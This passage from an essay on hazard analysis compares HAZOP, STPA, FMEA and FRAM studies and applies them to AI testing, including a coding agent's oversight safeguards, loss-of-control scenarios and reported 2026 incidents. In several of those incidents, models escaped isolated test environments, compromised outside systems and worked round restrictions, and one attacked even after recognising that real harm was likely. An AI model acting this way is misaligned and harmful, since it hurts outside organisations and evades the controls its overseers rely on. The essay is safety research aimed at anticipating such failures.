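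Sulaman and colleagues found no clear difference in the types of hazard the two methods identified, but STPA gave more detailed causes, such as delayed signals between components. STPA's fourth step is meant to find such causes, so a comparison that counts causes could favour STPA even when both methods identify the same number of hazards.

*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compares STPA with HAZOP on a container terminal where driverless carriers share the roads with trucks and pedestrians. At VTT in Finland, three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP for about the same length of time, and the two teams found mostly similar scenarios. Many of the dangers involved commands that came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, which a HAZOP team can find by adding "early" and "late" to its guide words. In the offline test, these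 words would have led the HAZOP team to some of the timing problems that appeared only in the STPA table.

The two teams exchanged some ideas at the start, when they agreed on the system's boundaries. Heikkilä and colleagues don't report how many scenarios there were. They agree that HAZOP helps less with a system that causes harm while working as designed, but they don't list any such hazards that the HAZOP team missed.

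The differences may be clearer between methods from different fields. Sulaman and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Stålhane and Sindre that compared FMEA with misuse cases, a software engineering method originally used to work out security requirements. Misuse cases were better for finding failures in how users interact with a system, and FMEA for finding failures in its inner workings. An AI test can have both kinds of failure, so this result is a better argument for combining methods than a low overlap between two general-purpose ones.

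### How much a change of team matters

In the clinic, car and container terminal comparisons, different people used each method. To find out how much of the difference in results comes from the method, researchers also need to know how much two teams' results differ when both use the same method.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams that each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of how staff prescribe, administer and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams came from two teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust, and 14 people took part in total. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

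The table below puts the three overlaps on the same scale. For the clinic, it counts a partial match as half a match.

| System | What differed between the lists | Entries | Share of each list also on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin clinic | Method (SWIFT or HFMEA) and people | 61 and 72 risks | 37% and 32% |
| Hospital antibiotics | People only (both teams used FMEA) | 50 and 50 failures | 34% and 34% |
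| Car collision avoidance | Method (STPA or FMEA) and analyst | 22 and 21 hazards | 50% and 62% |

The two FMEA teams agreed about as little as the clinic's groups, which used different methods. The low overlap in the clinic is therefore poor evidence that SWIFT and HFMEA find different kinds of hazard, since a change of people alone could have produced it. This doesn't prove that the choice of method is irrelevant, because the studies covered different processes and matched entries by different rules. The two hospitals may also have had different practices, in which case some of the differences between their lists were justified.

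Potts and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may account for the differences, but point out that structured methods are supposed to reduce such variation. This is a fair criticism of the methods, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them. To inform that choice, a trial needs at least two teams for each method.

The antibiotic teams also gave their failures markedly different ratings, including for severity. This is a reason to discount the clinic study's finding that the HFMEA group identified more serious risks, because the group itself judged how serious they were.

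An AI company that has completed one HAZOP of an offline test could therefore benefit as much from giving the same 28 prompts to a second team as from learning a second method. Using a second team would also be cheaper, because the company wouldn't need to train anyone in STPA. Any gaps in the design description would still affect the second team's analysis.

### What both teams can miss

At the clinic, both workshops inherited a serious gap from the diagram they used, which covered only what the service itself controlled. The most serious risks seemed to arise when patients moved between services. Clinic staff had already investigated several incidents, researchers had interviewed and observed people at work, and a governance board had discussed the service regularly. The investigations and observations pointed to communication with family doctors and other health services as a central problem,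 but it hardly came up in either workshop.

Both lists also contained little about which machine to use for the blood test and how to check its accuracy, although the board had spent considerable time on this. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood. The HFMEA group began to discuss whether patients understand their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure. The final list kept only a narrower entry about patients understanding a new dose.

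Potts and colleagues recommend recording issues that seem out of scope and reviewing them regularly. In the offline test, a facilitator could record these issues on a separate sheet. If someone mentioned the security office's muted alarms during a HAZOP of the network connection, the facilitator would write the remark down, and somebody would later decide whether the analysis should include the security office.

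The two groups together found about 110 distinct risks, and Potts and colleagues calculate from the overlap that there may be 190 in total. The calculation treats the groups as independent, but both used the same diagram. If the diagram led both to miss the same risks, the true total is probably higher.

For the antibiotics, Shebl and colleagues checked the FMEA teams' lists against a different standard, three years of incident reports from the hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved doses that patients never received, the most commonly reported problem. In the remaining two, the prescription gave the wrong route for the medicine. A senior doctor who later read the lists also noticed that they left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

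However, incident reports are far from complete. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk-assessment methods for patient safety* (Heideveld-Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues, 2019) reviews 20 studies of surgery, including one that compared observers with reporting systems over 211 operations. Observers recorded 65 departures from the expected course per 100 operations, while staff reported 7 per 100 on handwritten cards and 1 per 100 in the electronic system. Omitted doses may therefore be prominent in the hospitals' database partly because they are easy to notice and report, and the FMEA teams' true success rate could be higher or lower than 59%.

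The review concludes that direct observation is currently the best way to find hazards around surgery, though it notes that most studies reported little about the quality of their methods. Observation can't replace analysis of a system that exists only on paper. But an AI company could have somebody sit beside the run operator during a rehearsal of the offline test. The observer might notice that the operator starts the run without waiting for the result of the network check.

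Caseley and colleagues give Suokas's results for HAZOP as 89% for coverage (of the hazards within the method's scope) and 71% for validity (of the hazards in accident reports). These look better than the results for FMEA, but the validity figures (71% for HAZOP and 59% for FMEA) don't show that HAZOP is the better method, because they come from different industries and different kinds of accident record.

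Suokas's reliability figures varied much more. Analysts agreed completely on the hazards in only one of three studies. When Suokas also counted the deviations and the constant pitfalls in a workplace, reliability fell to as low as 50%. People who agree on what could happen may still disagree about how it would happen, so a researcher can make the same method look reliable or unreliable by choosing what to count.

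Two of the individual cases should also worry anyone who relies on a single expert. In one, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. In the other, the analysis missed more than 40% of the hazards in one subsystem, a gap that would be easy to overlook in an overall average.

### Comparisons by people who developed the method

Sulaman and colleagues observe that the earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA were done by people who had introduced STPA or helped to develop it. One of these comparisons examined a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean where the usual separation rules would prevent it. The STPA analysts identified 19 safety requirements that were in neither of two official analysis documents. This result is useful to the people who run the procedure, but a comparison of the methods would also need to count the official requirements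 that the STPA analysts would have missed without the documents.

Developers of a method are the people most likely to apply it correctly, but they may also put more effort into it than into its rival, or decide doubtful matches in its favour. In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review for Finland's nuclear safety programme, Teikari (2014) found that experience with STPA had been very positive so far but wanted more of it to come from independent users. Nine years later, Heikkilä and colleagues noted that the STPA handbook still gave no direct references for its claim that STPA outperforms every older method.

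The independent studies have not confirmed that claim. In the car study, FMEA produced eight hazards missing from the STPA, including the attacker. One careful analyst could have overlooked them by chance, but the handbook's claim covers every comparison, so a single exception counts against it.

### Structure against an open question

None of these trials included a group that simply answered "What could go wrong?" They compare one procedure with another, so they can't show how much any procedure adds to what people would have said without it. SWIFT and HFMEA could produce lists of similar length whether or not they are much better than an open question.

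In the clinic, the earlier staff interviews were the closest thing to an open question. Staff raised the problem of communication between services, which the two workshops largely missed. The interviews took place at another time and with other people, so the comparison isn't a fair one, but it does suggest that a conversation can uncover problems that a step-by-step analysis leaves out of its diagram. The pre-mortem trials did include brainstorming teams, but a pre-mortem is much less structured than HAZOP or STPA.

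An AI company could run the missing trial on its own tests. It could randomly assign 24 developers to eight teams of three and give every team two hours and the same description of the offline test. Four teams would use HAZOP. The other four would answer an open question silently in writing, then try again after being warned that most people miss about half. Someone who doesn't know which team wrote what would rewrite all the entries as hazards, so that a HAZOP team wouldn't get extra credit for listing five deviations with the same result.

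With four teams for each approach, the company could compare the overlap between two HAZOP teams with the overlap between a HAZOP team and an open-question team. If the two overlaps were about the same, the approach would matter less than the people. The company could also check each team's list of hazards against incidents from similar tests that the developers hadn't read about. It could detect only a large difference in yield with eight teams, but a small difference would hardly justify the cost of training everyone in HAZOP.

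## What hazard analyses of AI systems have found

The companies that build the most capable AI models seem to identify hazards mainly by asking people fairly open-ended questions. In 2025 Mylius looked at how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI describe this step in their safety frameworks, which are public documents that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. Some mentioned workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but none described a systematic method.

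That finding is about companies' descriptions of their methods. A HAZOP is also a workshop with experts, so a company that ran one could truthfully have used the same words. But an outsider who reads "workshops" can't tell which questions the experts answered or which parts of the system they considered.

### What the companies disclose now

Newer documents are not much more specific. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, OpenAI says it uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks but names none of them. It describes a broad assessment that draws on its own research and on feedback from academics, other independent experts, industry bodies and governments. This assessment produced four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably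 direct, modify or shut down a model. Much of the rest of the document is about measuring how dangerous a model is within each category.

OpenAI's rule for accepting risks would make a good hazard prompt. It requires the company to record its reasons, including the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. For the offline test, one such condition would be that the environment has an internet connection after all.

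In November OpenAI added *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it. All four respond to hazards that somebody has already named. OpenAI's most ambitious test does too. In it, several of the company's strongest models work together to try to reach the internet or break through the boundary around them. The test may reveal causes that no engineer would think of, but only causes of that same hazard.

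The document is more useful to a hazard team where OpenAI explains why research needs especially strict controls. Models at that stage haven't finished their safety training. Research can also involve larger setups than public use does. For example, OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work on a single mathematical problem. Models in training also take a huge number of actions that nobody reviews individually. All three points would be worth raising about the offline test.

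Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for risk reports and external review. In the first report, Anthropic concentrated on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still depend largely on self-reporting. Carlucci and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's framework, like those of the other two companies, ties security requirements to how capable a model is.

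METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements include conditions for halting development, the timing of evaluations, internal and external oversight, and procedures for updating the policy. These commitments determine what happens to a risk once it is on the list, so Mylius's description still seems to fit what companies publish.

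### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. According to Carlucci and colleagues, these risks include those from a company's internal use of its models, such as a model getting around its oversight mechanisms. Developers must also report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

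The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further on risk identification by calling for a structured process and scenarios of how each risk could come about. It also singles out four risks for companies to assess. The same four appear in OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI wrote partly to satisfy the Code and SB 53.

Neither set of rules requires companies to use HAZOP, STPA or any other particular method, which is defensible because there is little evidence that one method is better than another. The fixed categories are a bigger concern, because a company that has assessed all four legal categories may feel that it has finished, much as the mechanics who saw a fault tree with missing branches largely failed to notice the gap.

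The rules also concentrate on very large harms. OpenAI's example of severe harm is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its framework applies to models it has released, and only in some cases to models it uses internally. A test in which an unreleased model breaks into one small company's server could fall outside the rules both because the harm is too small and because the model is unreleased, even if everyone involved had thought of the possibility.

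Requirements for safety documents may also push developers to produce better hazard lists. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argues that structured safety documents should be required before any further reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) of its most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. Mylius argues that a safety case can't offer high assurance unless its writers have looked for hazards systematically. A systematic search isn't enough on its own, as the wrongly dismissed prompt in the HAZOP of the offline test showed, but it gives a reviewer something to check.

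### Three methods applied to one coding agent

The most detailed public analysis that applies such methods to an AI company is a June 2026 paper by Carlucci and colleagues. It concerns an agent that writes code inside a generic AI company and can change the company's software. The researchers assumed a fair number of safeguards, including monitoring, human review of code and restrictions on what the agent can run. They then looked for ways people could still lose the ability to constrain, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time.

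They used three methods that ask different questions:

| Method | Question | One of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| STECA (systems-theoretic early concept analysis) | Is the plan for governing the system complete and consistent? | Nobody is named as responsible for reporting incidents |
| STPA | How could a command become unsafe? | The oversight team shuts the agent down too late |
| FRAM (functional resonance analysis method) | Can safeguards that work as designed still weaken in everyday use? | Several safeguards loosen at the same time |

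STECA starts from a document that describes how people intend to run a system. AI companies don't publish one, so the researchers wrote their own from safety frameworks, risk reports, descriptions of individual AI models and legislation. They then modeled who controls what, with 15 controllers ranging from an automated monitor to an executive in charge of safety. They checked this control model for missing or inadequate elements and recorded about 50 items.

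The public record was fairly full on monitoring and enforcement. There, most of the items were about whether a known safeguard is good enough, for example whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is acceptable for an agent that acts much faster. It was thinner on who makes the rules. Four kinds of action had no named person or team to carry them out:

- keeping the policy on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
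- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

The second item is the most surprising, because the law already requires it and outsiders should be able to check that it happens.

Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap in the mechanisms that enforce rules. Companies describe four such mechanisms: access controls, lists of permitted commands, automatic tests of new code, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. But the documents don't identify who writes the rules that each mechanism enforces. A sandbox's strictness depends on its settings, and if nobody is responsible for them, nobody is likely to notice that a series of small exceptions has made them useless. The documents also identify someone who can extend a model's use before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it.

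The researchers note that the companies may have such people without disclosing it. This hardly matters to a company using the method on itself, because its staff can check in an afternoon whether someone is assigned to each box.

The STPA used a much smaller diagram, with an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent as controllers. It identified eight hazards. The paper traces one of them, safeguards that don't match what the model can do, to the command that shuts the agent down. The oversight team might give this command too late because the warning reached it late, or because it knew it should act but lost time getting a decision.

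FRAM analysts look at a system in which nobody makes a clear mistake. They describe it as a set of activities, such as writing code, reviewing it and setting policy, and ask what happens if several of them are at the sloppy end of acceptable on the same day. The researchers describe four patterns:

1. **Safeguards drift together.** One set of policies shapes the agent's permissions, the code reviews and the monitoring. If people relax those policies to save time or because they are tired of false alarms, all the safeguards weaken at once.
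2. **A new model arrives overnight.** The monitoring was set up for the old one.
3. **The agent's work becomes the standard.** Over months, the agent writes more and more of the tests and documentation that people use to judge its later work.
4. **Reviewers read the explanation first.** The agent submits its code together with its reasons. Even a careful reviewer may then check whether the code does what the agent intended, and never form an independent view.

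The first pattern is a reason to repeat the network check during a test that runs for months. The second applies directly to the offline test, because an environment that contained the last model may not contain the next one. The earlier exercises did not identify this hazard.

### Different findings from different places

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the methods work best in combination. They may well be right, but their study can't show it, because they applied STECA to governance, STPA to commands, and FRAM to everyday operations. Applying the same method to those three parts of the company would also have produced three different lists of hazards.

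Some of the findings also overlap. Using STECA, the researchers found that nobody is named as responsible for keeping the policies up to date, and the drift described in the FRAM analysis is what may happen as a result. Late monitoring appears in both the STPA and FRAM analyses. The researchers present these overlaps as links between the methods. Anyone compiling a single hazard list would have to decide how many of the findings to merge.

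The researchers reported dropping two FRAM patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it was only a matter of ordinary software quality. FRAM normally assumes that technology varies little and that everybody is doing their best. The researchers had to set aside the first assumption for an AI agent, and the second would fail if an agent were trying to avoid its monitors. FRAM also requires analysts to watch people at work, which nobody can do from public documents.

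One language model proposed reasons why each command might become unsafe, and a separate copy grouped those reasons. A language model also suggested possible FRAM patterns. The researchers reviewed the output and advise readers to treat the results as candidates. The paper therefore shows what the three methods can yield with a language model's help, but not what people would have found using the methods alone.

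### Other analyses of AI systems

Structured hazard analysis of AI is older than the current legislation. Khlaaf and colleagues developed a hazard analysis framework for code-writing models in 2022, and Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image systems in 2023. Both studies treated AI as part of a larger system whose hazards depend on how people build and use it.

Mylius's own analysis, also from 2025, started from a published sketch of a safety case for an AI research agent and used STPA to identify human and organisational causes that the sketch didn't contain. Mylius suggests using STPA to check the coverage of existing methods, a more modest aim than replacing them.

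STPA is based on STAMP, a theory of accidents. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) analysed a very simple control loop rather than one particular system. In the loop, people operate a system that contains an AI. For each part of the loop, they asked how an advanced AI could cause the people to lose control. Analysts can use the resulting table as a source of prompts in STPA's last two steps.

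One row of the table concerns the command to switch off an AI that has goals its designers didn't intend and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. The table links this scenario to characteristics of the AI, such as its awareness of its situation. An engineer responsible for a particular system can trace the hazard back to its cause, while a regulator can start from one of these characteristics and ask which hazards would disappear if AI systems lacked it.

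The researchers expect STPA, a method from aviation and similar fields, to work for AI because it already deals with systems that contain people, who can also deceive and whose thinking is also hard to inspect. It has covered organisations in which one chief executive controls thousands of people who are collectively more capable than the executive. The researchers concede that an AI may differ from people in its speed and in the scale on which it can deceive.

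The table covers only the simplest loop during operation. It leaves out groups of AI agents, AI systems that modify themselves, and people who want to cause harm. Barrett and colleagues also didn't compare their framework with any others, and they don't claim that it is the best. The structure helped them decide where to look, but they filled in the rows by thinking of possible scenarios, so the entries still depended on what occurred to them. As with the students' category headings, having more entries doesn't necessarily make the list more complete.

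### How much the demonstrations prove

All of these studies show that people can apply the methods to AI and get plausible results, which critics could reasonably have doubted. But the studies fall well short of showing that the methods find hazards developers would otherwise miss.

Carlucci and colleagues say that their findings wouldn't have emerged without the three methods, but they are comparing those methods with tests of the model itself, such as measurements of what it can do. Such tests could not have revealed that nobody owns the sandbox policy, though an open question to developers might have. An engineer asked "What could go wrong if an AI writes our code?" could easily answer that reviewers will believe whatever the AI tells them. Finding out would require asking developers, and none of the studies included a group that answered such a question. The experiment with Farsight did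 involve people who build AI applications, but it tested prompts, not STPA or FRAM.

Mylius's comparison has a similar weakness. The safety-case sketch wasn't meant to list every cause, so the causes that STPA added are not ones that its writers had looked for and missed. Mylius also followed only one of the threat model's 18 hazards. A test of how much STPA adds would need to compare its results with a list that the sketch's writers had spent the same amount of time making as complete as they could.

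The analysts were also outsiders who worked from public documents. A company's own staff will be better informed but more optimistic when they use the same methods, and nobody has measured which difference affects the results more.

Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their findings because they have no data on how often such things happen. Experts could supply a ranking, but a survey that asks them to rate a ready-made list of 24 risks measures only their priorities among those risks. They may all agree on the five worst while a more serious risk is missing from the list. A survey meant to discover hazards has to collect open-ended answers before it shows the list.

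### The 2026 incidents as a test

Accident reports provide an outside standard for judging hazard analyses, and AI developers published some in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own and encouraged other companies to conduct similar reviews.

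Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard it was to find all the incidents. The company first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, it found a fourth incident, dating from January, among records that search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, many from work unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for a Claude model to examine more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

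In all four cases, an outside partner had built the supposed simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner led to the open connection.

Had anyone named these hazards beforehand? Parts of them, yes. Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both in earlier publications about its models, as it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). And in April 2026, according to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic documented cases in which a model had worked its way round restrictions to reach the internet. (That can't count as a prediction of the January incident.)

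The combination of a model that will do harm to complete a task and an open connection was probably harder to foresee than either one alone. Such a model poses little danger to strangers if it really is in a simulation, and an open connection poses little danger if the model has no reason to attack anything. Anthropic has said that its testing before release did not lead it to expect the four incidents. One team may have known about the behaviour while another was responsible for the connection, and a hazard session with people from both teams could close that gap.

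Anthropic's 2025 report on its models shows how a document's scope affects this kind of test. Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. A break-in at an outside company contradicts that claim only if it leads to something far worse. Identifying a misconfigured test was not the report's purpose.

OpenAI's framework did better by a loose standard. Its definition of loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls, which the models did two months later. But that definition is broad enough to cover almost any escape, and it wouldn't have shown an engineer which connection to close. OpenAI's response suggests that its rules fell short. In August the company began to tighten its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned training run of this kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI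 Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The same test can be applied to the structured analyses. Carlucci and colleagues came close to passing it. They found no named author for the rules that a sandbox enforces, and in Anthropic's case nobody seems to have made sure that the company and its partner agreed on what the environment should allow. However, their analysis covered only the AI company, so it would have left out the partner, just as the HAZOP of the offline test left out the security office. All six losses on Mylius's list fall on the AI company, so harm to a stranger's computers would count only as damage to the company's reputation or as a fine.

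Their warning about a shutdown command that comes too late has held up better. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. This looks like the delay in the STPA, where the oversight team is warned but acts slowly. The match is less impressive than it seems, though, because every STPA has a column for commands given at the wrong time, and "too late" is the obvious entry for any command to stop.

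Distinguishing a late command from an ineffective one still helps in judging the remedy. OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but that would have saved little of the two and a half hours if people spent the time deciding whether to give the order. The more relevant change is that the work now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

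Some methods would have missed the hazard in a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. A HAZOP team that compared the connection with its design intent would have found no deviation, because the connection was supposed to be open. STPA analysts might have asked what the model could do to outsiders if their list of losses included harm to outsiders.

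Anthropic's follow-up also bears on whether an STPA analyst should draw the model as a controller with its own picture of the situation, a choice the method leaves open. When Anthropic altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it recognised that real harm had become more likely. An analyst who stopped at "the model believes it is in a simulation" would have recommended better feedback, in the form of a clearer signal, and left the hazard in place. STPA also has the analyst examine whether the controller's way of choosing commands is inadequate, which is more useful here.

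People inside a company may have thought of a hazard that its public documents omit. An engineer may have raised it in a meeting, or it may be in a hazard log that outsiders never see. Companies also have a legitimate reason not to publish a list of ways their safeguards could fail. Carlucci and colleagues therefore suggest publishing summary figures and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could then run a proper version of the test by checking whether any hazard list the company wrote before January 2026 included a test environment with an unnoticed internet connection.

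## Combining the lists and estimating what is missing

None of the comparisons shows that any one method finds every hazard, and changing the participants can alter a list as much as changing the method. A developer with time for more than one session has to choose their order, because what people hear in one session affects what they think of in the next.

### Which method comes first

It makes sense to start with the least structured method:

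1. Everyone who knows the test answers the open question alone and in writing. Nobody can write an independent list after hearing their colleagues' ideas.
2. People who didn't build the system hold a brainstorm.
3. The team holds a pre-mortem. An assumed failure directs everyone's attention to one loss, so it should come after the freer exercises, and the earlier answers help the leader choose failures with different victims.
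4. The team applies HAZOP or STPA to the parts that matter most. These methods take the most time, and by now the team has some idea where to spend it.

De Jong recommends brainstorming before the functional analysis in air traffic control, for two reasons. First, people who have just studied functional failures tend to keep thinking of them, which makes them much less productive in a brainstorm. Brainstorming first does not cause a similar problem, because analysts who go through a list of functions will cover the same functions either way. Second, an early brainstorm can save work. If it reveals that the taxiways themselves are dangerous, the planners may redesign them before anyone has analyzed the old design in detail.

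For the first reason, de Jong cites a meeting with Bernard Nijstad, one of the psychologists who studied production blocking, rather than a trial that varied the order. The advice does fit the experiment with sample objectives.

There is a case for doing the HAZOP first. It forces the team to describe the system properly, which helps outsiders understand it before they brainstorm. The remarks that the facilitator set aside as out of scope would also be a good starting point for the brainstorm. De Jong accepts this order only if different people take part in the brainstorm. Using outsiders who weren't at the HAZOP removes most of the first objection but not the second, so I would be inclined to brainstorm first unless the outsiders are available only later.

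For the last step, Mylius points out that analysts can apply STPA in stages, starting with the most important losses. In the offline test, the team could begin with damage to outside organisations, which would lead it to the network connection and the stop procedure.

### A plan for a half-day and a plan for several weeks

A half-day plan for the offline test might look like this. De Jong prefers mornings because people are fresher.

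| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| The day before | Everyone answers the open question alone in writing, reads that most people miss about half, and tries to double their list |
| 9:00 | The test designer explains the test, and two outsiders ask questions |
| 9:30 | The outsiders brainstorm, beginning with ten minutes of silent writing |
| 10:15 | Break |
| 10:25 | Everyone writes down causes for three assumed failures, then reads them out |
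| 11:10 | Break |
| 11:20 | The team applies the seven guide words to the network connection and the stop procedure |
| 12:20 | Everyone adds anything still missing, and the leader picks two people to merge the lists |
| 12:30 | End |

An hour allows about four minutes for each of the fourteen prompts. That is enough time to record the main causes but not to trace them all, and nobody rates the hazards that morning.

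With several weeks, the company can use separate groups and give the structured methods more time:

1. **Week 1:** The developers freeze the description of the test. People write their answers alone, and an interviewer follows up. Somebody outside the team collects past incidents but doesn't circulate them yet.
2. **Week 2:** Two pairs of outsiders brainstorm separately, and the team holds a pre-mortem.
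3. **Week 3:** Two people merge the lists. The team agrees on the losses, and two others each draw a control structure.
4. **Week 4:** Two teams separately apply the same guide words to the most important parts. If an experienced STPA practitioner is available, a small group analyses the most important commands.
5. **Week 5:** The company adds hazards from past incidents and language models, merges everything again and estimates what is missing.
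6. **Week 6:** People rate the hazards and assign the actions.

The idea of freezing the description comes from de Jong, who warns that an analysis loses its value if the operation changes in the meantime. AI developers may find this hard. If a more capable model replaces the old one in week 3, the team has to revisit every entry that depends on what the model can do.

### Merging the lists

Caseley and colleagues describe the four classes that the auditors used to sort their comparisons of the two defence contractors' hazard logs. The examples here come from the offline test.

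| Class | First list | Second list | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same wording and meaning | Programs that the model has started can keep running after the stop command | The model stops, but its programs keep running | Merge |
| 2. Different wording, clearly the same meaning | The model can send commands to computers outside the test environment | The internet is reachable as well as the test machines | Merge and keep both wordings |
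| 3. One entry matches several, or several match several | The test can make a dangerous model look harmless | Some tools are broken; the model can't reach some targets | Count one hazard and list the specific entries as causes |
| 4. No match | The hidden text is readable without breaking into anything | – | Keep |

The people merging the lists should agree on a rule for class 3 before they start, or they may unconsciously choose whichever rule gives the better-looking overlap.

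A hazard that only one person mentioned is worth keeping, because finding such hazards is the main benefit of having a second list. Some turn out to apply to only one design, while others were missed in the other list. The Ministry of Defence told the winning contractor about some hazards it might have missed.

The same hazard can have different severity ratings on two lists. The contractors agreed on severity for only 23 of their 35 matched hazards. Their ratings differed by one step for seven hazards and by two steps for three. For the remaining two, the ratings were three steps apart, with one contractor calling the outcome negligible and the other catastrophic. Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. A merged list should therefore keep both ratings until somebody has found out why they differ.

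Software can suggest matches, but it can't yet reliably decide which are correct. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares STPA analyses by different language models. It originally matched entries by their identifiers, and reported total disagreement when models used different names for the same controller. The current version counts shared words. When the researchers compared meanings instead, the match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points higher. They consider this higher rate an upper bound, so the true overlap could be almost anywhere between the two rates.

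### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between two matched lists gives a rough idea of how many hazards are on neither. Biologists use the same reasoning in capture-recapture. They catch some animals, tag and release them, then make a second catch. If half of the second catch has tags, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

For hazards, call the true total N, the lengths of the two lists N1 and N2, and the number in common N12. If the teams work independently, the first team should find the same share of the second team's hazards as it finds of all hazards:

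N12 ÷ N2 = N1 ÷ N

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

N = N1 × N2 ÷ N12

If one team lists 20 hazards and another lists 30, with 15 on both lists, the estimated total is 40. The teams have found 35 distinct hazards, so about five are missing.

Caseley and colleagues applied the formula to the two contractors:

| Stage | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | In common | Distinct hazards found | Estimated total |
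|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, including optional enhancements | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Midpoint, excluding them | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

At the midpoint, the contractors had apparently found 64 of about 84 hazards. By the end, they had found 46 of about 47.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Part of it comes from a change in scope, because the ministry abandoned the enhancements. They account for only eight entries, but none had a match, so leaving them out lowers the estimate by 16. Even without them, the contractors had listed 56 distinct hazards at the midpoint, nine more than the final estimate of the total. Design changes may have removed some hazards, and the contractors may have merged others. The result also depends on how strict the second auditor was. With 30 matches instead of 35, the final estimate would have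 been about 55, with about four hazards missing.

The formula also depends on the teams being independent, and they rarely are. These invented cases show what happens when a system has 40 hazards and each team finds 20 of them on average:

| Case | Average overlap | Hazards found by at least one team | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team has a 50% chance of finding any hazard | 10 | 30 | 40 |
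| Both teams find 90% of the 20 easy hazards and 10% of the 20 hard ones | 16.4 | 23.6 | 24 |
| One team finds 90% of the 20 technical hazards and 10% of the 20 organisational ones, and the other does the reverse | 3.6 | 36.4 | 111 |

In the second case, the teams appear to have found nearly all the hazards, but they missed 16. In the third, they appear to have missed about 75, but they actually missed about four.

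Both errors come from covariance between the two teams' chances of finding each hazard. If c is that covariance divided by the product of the teams' average chances, the estimate averages roughly N ÷ (1 + c). The estimate is too low when c is positive, which happens if the hazards that are easy for one team are also easy for the other. If each team is good at finding what the other misses, c is negative and the estimate is too high. In the table, c is 0, then 0.64, then −0.64.

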